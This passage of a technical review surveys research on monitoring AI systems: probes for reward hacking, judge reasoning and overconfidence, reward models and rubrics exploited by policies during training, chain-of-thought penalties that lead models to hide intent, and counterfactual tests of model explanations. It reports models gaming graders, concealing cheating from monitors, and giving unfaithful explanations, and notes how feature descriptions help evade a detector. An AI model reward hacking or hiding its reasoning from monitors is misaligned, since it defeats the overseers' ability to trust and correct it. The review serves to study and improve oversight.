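where *r*(in) and *r*(out) are the prices per token and *n* is the number of times the monitor answers, since some monitors average several answers into one score. Take a transcript of 20,000 tokens in 40 messages, and suppose that reading costs $1 per million tokens and writing costs $5. If the monitor reads each message once, reading costs 2 cents. If it also writes five rationales of 300 tokens for each message, the writing costs 30 cents. If it writes a single word per message, and the developer takes the score from the probability of that word, the writing costs a fiftieth of a cent. For 100,000 transcripts, the totals are about $32,000 with rationales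 and $2,000 without.

#### Transfer to new cases

A probe is of limited use if it detects only the kind of case it was trained on. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that seem to do better. Goodfire compared average activations on simple, artificial coding examples and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To see what the direction represented, its researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly, and found a passage about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests and another about an image-processing model that hid information in its output to make its task easier. Neither passage is about coding shortcuts, so the direction probably represents something like gaming a measure.

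Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch reward hacking that monitors reading the chain of thought miss. The second finding is a good reason to use both probes and monitors, but it doesn't show which is more accurate, since the monitors may also catch cases that the probes miss. The definition of a hack also matters. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models, but its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory, which are milder than changing a test.

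Other results on transfer are mixed. The probe in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* worked on new scenarios but not on a different genre of compliance problem, and refitting it on fine-tuned models didn't help. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to detect lies by four large language models. The networks first received only the reply, then also word probabilities, then the model's layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. Adding the first of those layers made an important difference, but more access did not always help with types of lie absent from the training data.

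Language-model monitors can also fail to transfer to new kinds of misbehaviour once a developer trains them for a particular job. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 153,581 examples of good and bad behaviour, and it improved mostly on misbehaviour like that in the examples. With a general-purpose model that follows a written policy, a developer can cover a new kind of case by rewriting the policy, whereas a probe needs new examples.

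### Asking for reasons before the verdict

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether monitors give better verdicts when they write their reasons first. They used two tasks, recognising unsafe text and recognising answers that the supplied documents don't support. Accuracy usually went up when models gave reasons first. But when the researchers allowed only 1% of harmless cases to be flagged, one safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasons and only 13.8% with them.

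The cause seems to be overconfidence. In one case, the model's probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. To keep false flags at 1%, a developer has to set the threshold above the scores of 99 in every 100 harmless messages. If reasoning has pushed five of those 100 scores close to certainty, the threshold has to be close to certainty too, and many unsafe messages fall below it. Accuracy doesn't reveal this because a wrong verdict counts as one error whether the model's confidence was 51% or 99%.

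Chegini and colleagues also asked a model called QwQ-32B to write its confidence as a number. These are the average shares of unsafe texts that it caught with false flags at 1%:

| Source of the score | Verdict only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict word | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Written number | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The model's written number improved when it gave reasons, but it was still worse than the probability of the verdict word. The two ranked cases in much the same order overall, but the model used only a few different numbers, so many harmless texts shared the highest ones with unsafe texts and no threshold could separate them.

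Giving reasons doesn't always reduce detection at a strict threshold. On questions about COVID-19 documents, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasons and 26.6% without. It made few false accusations on this dataset when it reasoned, so there were few overconfident mistakes to raise the threshold. Averaging the scores from the two modes increased detection to 79.2%, and on the task's other datasets the average generally did about as well as the better mode. A developer who can run a monitor twice can therefore get its reasons without relying only on the score that follows them.

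In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models the correct answers to 600 difficult exam questions and asked them to mark other answers against these. Reducing the reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither the models' accuracy nor their leniency. This is a weak test of whether more reasoning helps, because comparing an answer with the correct one is fairly easy. For 553 of the 600 items, the researchers also treated the judges' majority verdict as the truth, which makes it hard for any setting to look worse than another.

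The choice of numeric scale had a clearer effect. In a separate task, judges rated how toxic or positive a sentence was, and changing only the scale shifted a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points on a range from 1 to 7. Judges rated toxicity too high on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. Scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 gave slightly more accurate ratings than the two coarser ones.

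More reasoning can't make up for evidence that is missing from the text. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested whether monitors could tell from a model's written reasoning that a nudge had changed its behaviour. One version of the monitor had to analyse the reasoning step by step, and another had to quote every relevant passage before judging. When the nudge was only implied, five versions of the monitor detected its influence in 4–23% of cases in one setting and 14–20% in another. At least one of the five detected it in only 27% and 21% of cases, compared with 88% and 62% when the nudge was explicit.

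Seeing the reasoning of the model under review can make a judge less accurate. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), judges assessed answers to factual questions, only 23.2% of which were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning, so its accuracy fell from 58.2% to 33.2%. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 74.0%. Giving a judge the correct answer doesn't always prevent errors either. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a jury of language models had the reference answer and still marked only 4 of 34 incorrect security analyses as incorrect. One of the analyses it accepted was coherent but wrong about the security flaw.

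### Features with written descriptions

A list of SAE features, each with a short written description, lies between a score and free text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists to detect AI-written text. The task doesn't involve overseeing an agent, but it lets researchers measure directly how much using the descriptions reduces accuracy.

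They took SAE features from four layers of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, and had Gemini describe each in up to 20 words. To test a description, they gave it to Gemini with 50 documents and asked how strongly the feature would respond to each. They kept only features whose predicted and real responses had a correlation of at least about 0.7. A weighted sum of the remaining features gave the verdict, much as in a linear probe, so a reader can see which described features contributed most.

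The table compares three such detectors with an ordinary, opaque one. The figures are F1 scores, which fall when a detector misses AI text or wrongly flags human text. An arrow shows the effect of removing the poorly described features.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of text | New kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque detector | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Features of the ordinary model | 91.4 → 89.4 | 88.9 → 80.9 |
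| The same, after further SAE training on texts like these | 92.6 → 91.0 | 92.2 → 92.2 |
| Features of the opaque detector itself | 97.5 → 96.8 | 76.1 → 75.4 |

On familiar text, requiring good descriptions lowered scores by at most two points, while using the ordinary model instead of one trained for the task lowered them more. On new text, the two detectors built on the ordinary model beat the opaque one, even without their poorly described features. The detector built from the opaque detector's own features also failed to generalise. Interpretability therefore reduced accuracy on familiar text, but not in every comparison. The tests used only one small base model, so it is hard to know how often the same would happen elsewhere.

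Dugan and colleagues then checked whether the descriptions matched what the detectors did. They asked Gemini to rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time, and compared the change in the verdict with that feature's calculated contribution. The correlations were 0.69–0.81 for academic peer reviews and 0.36–0.62 for more varied text. In all six comparisons, the correlation was higher when the detector used only well-described features, which is evidence that the test of descriptions is useful for selecting features.

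Every trained detector was almost perfect on the peer reviews, which would have looked like a success from the score alone. The feature descriptions also showed that the detectors relied partly on formatting quirks. One feature, for double colons after bold headings, was active in 11 human reviews and 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o. A person can confirm a description this specific with a text search and then decide whether the detector should use the feature.

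Descriptions that are too broad are harder to catch. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", then the description "the name Tom" will get a perfect score even though it is too broad. When Dugan and colleagues informally turned some descriptions into search patterns, about half matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

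The list also helps people who want to avoid detection. A simple request to make AI text sound more human changed at most 8.7% of the verdicts. When the request included the active features and their descriptions, three rounds of rewriting changed between 60% and 100% of them.

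## Reward model studies: scores, critiques and rubrics

Reinforcement learning is a much harder test of an output form than three rounds of rewriting. The model in training, called the policy, writes thousands of responses. The training program can't distinguish better responses from ones the reward model overrated by mistake, so it reinforces both.

### How each form becomes a reward

A scalar reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. Its score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation, as in a linear probe. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response. The loss for one pair is

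*L* = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

where *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ is the preferred response, *y*⁻ is the other one, *r* is the score, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, so a single score has no meaning on its own. The loss also doesn't capture why people preferred a response. If they usually chose the longer one, a model that only measured length would do quite well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this compression: a valid proof and an invented argument can receive the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. Developers usually limit the damage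 by subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the original model.

A generative reward model reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique, and ends with a verdict of A or B. In the usual training method, the model gets a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if not. Training doesn't score the critique itself, so critiques improve only if better ones lead to more correct verdicts.

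A rubric splits the judgement into criteria written for each prompt, each with a weight. A language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program combines the answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

*R* = [Σ *w* · *g* (desirable criteria) + Σ |*w*| · (1 − *g*) (undesirable criteria)] / Σ |*w*| (all criteria)

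Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for advice about ibuprofen gives 5 points for stating the maximum daily dose, 3 for saying to take it with food, and −2 for recommending aspirin as well. A response that only states the dose scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A response that does all three scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8, despite the bad advice about aspirin. A person who reads the itemised grades will see the problem, but the training program receives only the total scores.

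### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A judge can reach the right verdict and still give a flawed critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons in which expert annotators explained their choices. Correct verdicts with flawed critiques were common, at a rate of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. On a standard set of maths problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

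In one example, two responses explained the causes of the French Revolution. The human annotator preferred the first because the second contained historical errors. The reward model also chose the first, but it wrote that both were factually correct and that the first was better structured.

When there are only two options, it is easy to be right by luck. Suppose a judge finds a sound reason in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so its accuracy is 80%, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are luck. Now suppose a model solves 60% of maths problems properly and picks one of 1,000 plausible numbers for each of the others. Luck adds only 0.04 percentage points to its accuracy, and fewer than one in a thousand of its correct answers is a guess. Multiple-choice maths questions have the same weakness as pairwise judging, so developers often remove them from training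 data or turn them into fill-in-the-blank questions, but they can't do that with a comparison of two responses.

In the pairwise results, a critique counts as "flawed" if it doesn't match the main points of the human critique, so it could get this label even if it identified a real fault that the annotator left out. The maths solutions were instead compared with a reference solution. The gap between the two tasks is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact percentages depend on what the annotators chose to write down.

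A test on 49 critiques supports using human critiques as the standard. The researchers labelled the critiques by hand and checked whether language models could reproduce the labels. When the models judged only whether each critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 36 of the 49 labels and GPT-4o-mini matched 13, which is worse than chance. When they instead compared the main points of each critique with those of the human one, Gemini matched 45 and GPT-4o-mini matched 36. The sample is small, but it suggests that even a cheap model can check free text fairly well if it has a reliable reference to compare the text with.

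#### Rationale consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turn the comparison with human reasons into a measure called rationale consistency. It works like this:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotator's explanation into separate reasons, keeping specific ones and dropping general impressions.
2. The judge under test lists its five most important reasons, then gives its verdict.
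3. Another model matches the two lists and rates each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can count only once, so one broad statement can't match several human reasons.
4. The total is divided by the number of human reasons, and the result is averaged over all the comparisons.

One comparison is between two advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotator gave four reasons: response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, while response B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred B, but o3 gave three of the four reasons, for a score of 75%, while o3-mini gave none. o3-mini praised B for including the heading "Under 100 Characters" and never checked whether either response kept to the limit.

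Across 19 models, the best rationale consistency was only about 0.4. The score for o3-mini was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The choice of model for the matching step made little difference. The measure counts how many of the human reasons a judge found, but not how many of the judge's own reasons were false. It also can't show whether the listed reasons produced the verdict. The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model is pretending to share its developers' goals. These results don't involve pretence, and guessing would explain them.

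### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

To train better judges, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rewards the list of reasons by its average precision:

AP = Σ (precision at *k*, for each position *k* with a match) / number of human reasons

Precision at *k* is the share of the judge's first *k* reasons that match a human one. Suppose the annotator gave four reasons and the judge lists five, of which the first, third and fourth match. The precisions at those positions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4. Their sum, 2.42, divided by the annotator's four reasons gives a reward of 0.60. If the same three reasons came third, fourth and fifth, the precisions would be 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and the reward would be 0.36. The judge therefore does best by putting the most important reasons first.

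The final reward is the average precision if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, however good the reasons. A right verdict with the first list earns 0.60. A right verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing, although verdict-only training would have given it full marks. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that didn't fit its own reasoning.

They trained two Qwen3 judges, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, using each kind of reward:

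| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RM-Bench, 14B judge | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench, 30B judge | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench, 14B judge | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench, 30B judge | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Policy trained with the 30B judge, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |
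| Policy trained with the 30B judge, hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy improved substantially, especially on JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, but the improvement on hard prompts is within the margin of error. Verdict-only training lowered the judge's rationale consistency, which had been 25.1% on HelpSteer3 and 23.9% on creative writing before training. On creative writing, the combined reward did little more than prevent that decline.

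Verdict-only training also made the critiques harder to check. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and more of the reasons were too vague to confirm or refute. A reason such as "the code has a logical error" sounds professional but doesn't locate the error. Under the combined reward, one-sided praise almost disappeared, and 98.7% of reasons cited specific evidence. (A language model classified the reasons, and a reason can cite specific evidence and still be wrong about it.) Developers who want critiques that people can check probably have to reward checkable critiques directly, because rewarding only accurate verdicts won't produce them.

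The main obstacle is that human explanations are expensive. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* addresses this by training a second model on the cases that have human critiques, then using it to predict the reward for critiques in the other cases. The researchers keep updating this model during training because the judge's critiques change. The results were comparable to those with human critiques for every case, but the critiques are now checked by another learned score, which the judge could in principle learn to exploit. The researchers had already found that rewarding a critique only for covering the human points tended to cause reward hacking, so they chose a measure that also penalises extra points.

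### When a policy trains against a score

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily scalar reward models score worse responses above better ones. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a similar-looking one with a specific defect, such as false authority, flattery or polished writing that hides a mistake. For the legal and compliance questions, two lawyers wrote or revised the good responses, and a language model produced defective versions of almost the same length.

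Eight scalar reward models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of test pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Every model fell below 70% on at least one kind of defect. The lowest result was 21%, from one model on pairs where the bad response was overconfident. Larger models weren't reliably better, since one with 20 billion parameters did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

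Because a scalar score is a weighted sum, Liu and colleagues could repair some of these faults without retraining. They took pairs that had fooled a model, averaged the difference in activations between the defective and the good response, and removed the part of the model's weights that lay along this direction. For example, if the weights were (3, 4) and a defect shifted only the first activation, the edited weights would be (0, 4) and the defect would no longer affect the score. In practice, they removed several directions at once and often subtracted more than the full amount. Accuracy on the targeted defects rose by 15 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model, and accuracy on the others changed by less than 5.

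The benchmark uses fixed pairs, so it shows that the models have weaknesses but not how quickly a policy would find them or whether it would find new ones after the edit.

### When a policy trains against a critique

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, did train policies against both forms. They were building a chatbot for emotional support, and they compared WorldPM-72B, a scalar model that they had fine-tuned on their preference data, with a generative judge trained on the same data. The scalar model looked better beforehand. It chose the preferred response in 98.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 93.3% for the generative judge, and in 78.3% of pairs from a different source, compared with 69.0%. (The generative judge faced a stricter test, because it had to choose correctly with the responses in both orders.)

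The ranking reversed when the two models were used for training, where the generative judge did better. With the scalar model, the policy's responses soon grew to the maximum length, and the reward rose regardless of their quality. The preferred responses in the scalar model's training data had tended to be longer, so it had learned to reward length itself. With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily without a similar collapse.

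It is unclear how much of this is due to the critique. The generative judge compared each response with a good reference response and returned only pass or fail. When the researchers also gave the scalar model a reference response, exploitation began after about 4,000 samples instead of 3,000, and pass/fail rewards also delayed it. The two models also differed in size, and the generative judge worked alongside a second reward model that checked whether the chatbot sounded human.

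That second reward model was also generative. One version, which read each message without the rest of the conversation, was right about 91% of the time on both ordinary and deliberately difficult test cases. Policies still exploited it severely, producing text that sounded natural but made little sense in context. The version that also read the conversation was right on only 31% of the difficult cases, but it was the only one that worked in training. A good score on held-out examples can therefore be misleading for generative judges too.

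Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) compare output forms more cleanly in *ScalePRM*. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model to check maths solutions in three ways. The policy's reward always depended only on the final verdict, so the three versions differed mainly in what the verifier wrote before it.

| What the verifier writes | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Policy's accuracy after training |
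|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | – | 33.5% |
| A judgement of each step, then a verdict | 67.5 | 34.0% |
| Reasons and a judgement for each step, then a verdict | 65.7 | 41.1% |
| No verifier: a program compares the answer with the correct one | – | 38.0% |

Written reasons made the verifier slightly worse at locating mistakes but much better as a source of reward. The policy trained with this reward outperformed one trained on the correct answers. This is encouraging for critiques, but the result comes from one small policy and one subject, maths, where solutions are easier to check than emotional support.

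It also depended on strict rules about the format of a solution. Without them, policies misled the verifier about what it was checking and earned perfect rewards while their accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. When Rahman and colleagues added rewards for individual steps, some policies changed how they laid out their solutions instead of improving them. Written reasons therefore didn't stop policies from exploiting the verifier. An ordinary program stopped the worst case by rejecting badly formatted solutions, regardless of the verifier's verdict.

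Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward that used no verifier and was based on how many of the policy's 16 answers to a problem agreed. Torrielli and colleagues had found such agreement useful for estimating an activation oracle's confidence. Rewarding agreement worked about as well as rewarding correct answers at first, but collapsed after 150 steps because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A signal that is informative about a finished model can stop being informative when a model is rewarded for producing it.

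### When a policy trains against a rubric

Rubrics seem like a sensible compromise because each criterion is a narrow question that a reader can check. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways rubrics can still fail. The grader may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may omit something important.

To study the first, they trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit, and counted a credit as wrong if all three leading models on a panel rejected it. With the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. The true shares are probably higher, since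 the panel had to be unanimous.

In about a third of 53,447 cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, the response met only part of the criterion. In another third, the grader read something into the response that wasn't there, and in the rest it accepted a claim that was only similar or on the same topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one but in nearly the same proportions, so a better grader seems to make fewer errors, but of the same kinds.

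A better grader can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. On medical questions with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model's response for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's response for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

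About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9% rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than they can list everything that might be wrong with it. A monitor has the same difficulty when it has to support a report that nothing is wrong. The trained model's responses became longer and contained more false claims, which fits the rubrics' emphasis on inclusion, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics.

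In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence with newer models and a different pair of judges. On medical questions, the score from the judge used in training climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much, peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Consistent harshness or generosity in either judge can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose, because it would shift that judge's whole curve up or down.

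Their remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no particular criterion reliably earns the policy a reward. Within a step, all responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so they remain comparable. Late in training, the stronger judge gave an average score of 57.4% on science questions with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 50.4% without dropout. On medical questions, the averages were 30.1% and 28.2%. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

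Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and the method drops each criterion with a probability of 50%, it removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole, which helped further.

Other work tries to catch the problem earlier. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so that they can tell when a policy starts to exploit them. They also test whether an AI agent can spot that moment in the training logs.

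Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its responses, and measured how likely the policy would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rose while the policy was learning what the rubric asked for. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training grader's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it. A developer could use this likelihood to decide when to stop training.

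### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

A developer can also turn a monitor's flags into a reward signal by subtracting points whenever the monitor finds something suspicious in the policy's chain of thought. In 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor reading a coding agent's reasoning and actions was very good at catching attempts to subvert tests. The agent had found two such hacks during training that worked in nearly every environment, so penalising the flagged reasoning seemed an obvious next step.

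Penalising models for cheating that a monitor finds in their written reasoning turned out to be risky. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the penalty may improve performance in the short run but doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and "can cause a model to hide its intent". A policy can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it, and the monitor receives the same clean text in both cases. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models. The HACKTRACE penalties, which were based on activations instead of written reasoning, reduced cheating itself, though only in one small model.

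The later paper *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that avoiding the penalty isn't always enough to keep monitors accurate. On two of the tasks, involving maths problems and formal proofs, monitors became much less accurate even when the policy was rewarded only for the task. Adding a penalty from the monitor slowed the policy in learning to cheat but didn't prevent it, and the policy's reasoning became less informative sooner. The paper proposes an extra reward based on mutual information, a measure of how much a reader can learn about the output from the reasoning. This reward needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour, and on two of the three tasks it kept the monitor about as accurate as a reward that used labels did.

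*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training with rewards for checkable answers can unintentionally make reasoning easier to monitor, although the effect varies with the training and the difficulty of the problems. Developers therefore can't assume that training will make reasoning easier or harder to monitor, and need to measure the effect. The tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* are designed for this.

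They can also apply this pressure by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, errors at Anthropic exposed about 8% of reasoning to the reward function. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on monitoring reasoning. But misleading reasoning could lead people to mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident, and a later model whose training starts with that reasoning could also learn to hide its intentions.

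## Counterfactual experiments on explanations of behaviour

Misleading reasoning does less harm if someone can tell it is misleading. Although nobody can look up a model's reasons, anyone with access to the model can test its explanation by using it to predict the model's response to a different input, and then trying that input. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, its answer is correct, but its explanation was a poor guide to its behaviour.

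*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) says an explanation has counterfactual simulatability if people can infer from it what the model will do with related inputs. People can then check a free-text explanation by comparing these predictions with what the model does, even if nobody can determine what happened inside the model.

An explanation's precision is the share of people's predictions based on it that match what the model does. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered no. The explanation was factually correct but gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

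On yes/no questions, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01–0.02), although different people's ratings correlated with each other (about 0.38). So rewarding models for explanations people like probably won't make the explanations better guides to the models' behaviour.

### How much an explanation adds

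A precision of 80% can flatter an explanation, because readers might have guessed most of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had other language models predict each answer twice, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (*A*(with) − *A*(without)) / (1 − *A*(without))

where *A* is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they have removed a quarter of the errors, and the NSG is 0.25.

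The questions came from real datasets. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. The predictors would then predict its decision about another patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models tested, with an NSG of 11–37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

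Between 5% and 15% of explanations were bad enough that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

This setting favours explanations because each input is a short list of features and there are only two possible answers. When the output is free text, it is harder even to decide whether a prediction came true. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that explanations helped people predict a model's summaries but were much less useful for predicting its medical suggestions.

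### Finding causes that nobody planted

Much of the research on explanations plants a known cue in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and checks whether the model admits to following it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted causes that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

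1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one, it writes a yes/no question that another model can answer from a single response. This question stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** Opus edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. After each edit, the model under study answers another 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses the fixed question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
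4. **Verify.** A judge model rates how well the experiments support Opus's explanation, and CHIVE discards the weakly supported investigations.

In the paper's main example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said 2 to 9. These are some of the edits that Opus tried:

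| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment saying what each argument does | 73% |

The results fit Opus's explanation that Gemma is misled by names that suggest a range, and they count against the idea that the rest of the script confused Gemma.

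Even so, Karvonen and colleagues don't treat such explanations as known answers. They find many compelling but expect some to be partly wrong or to omit an important cause. The measured outcomes are safer to rely on, because an edit's effect doesn't depend on who proposed the edit or why. A weaker investigator might choose less interesting experiments, but the results would be just as valid.

They turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They drop claims in between. This gap is sensible because 30 responses give only a rough estimate. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, the difference in measured rates between two batches of 30 still has a standard deviation of about 13 points.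 The false claims are also fairly hard to spot, since Opus had picked each one as worth testing.

An investigation costs $1–2 in fees for the Claude models, excluding the cost of running the model under study. That is cheap for a tested explanation of one puzzling behaviour, but far too expensive to repeat for every transcript a developer collects.

### Whether interpretability tools helped

If a tool's output explains a behaviour, it should help someone predict which edits would change that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model a transcript and a claim, and asked it for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, the predictor could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The predictor wrote its own questions for the oracle. The NLA and SAE returned descriptions of the activations at up to 32 tokens per call.

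The table shows AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

| Predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help Opus with claims about Qwen3-8B either. Karvonen and colleagues tried more calls and more tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight, but none of this improved the results.

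The predictors did use the tools' output, and it sometimes helped. In one case, Gemma had misread a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA text repeated this idea at every token of Gemma's explanation and never mentioned the surrounding code. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat the mistake if it saw the fragment alone.

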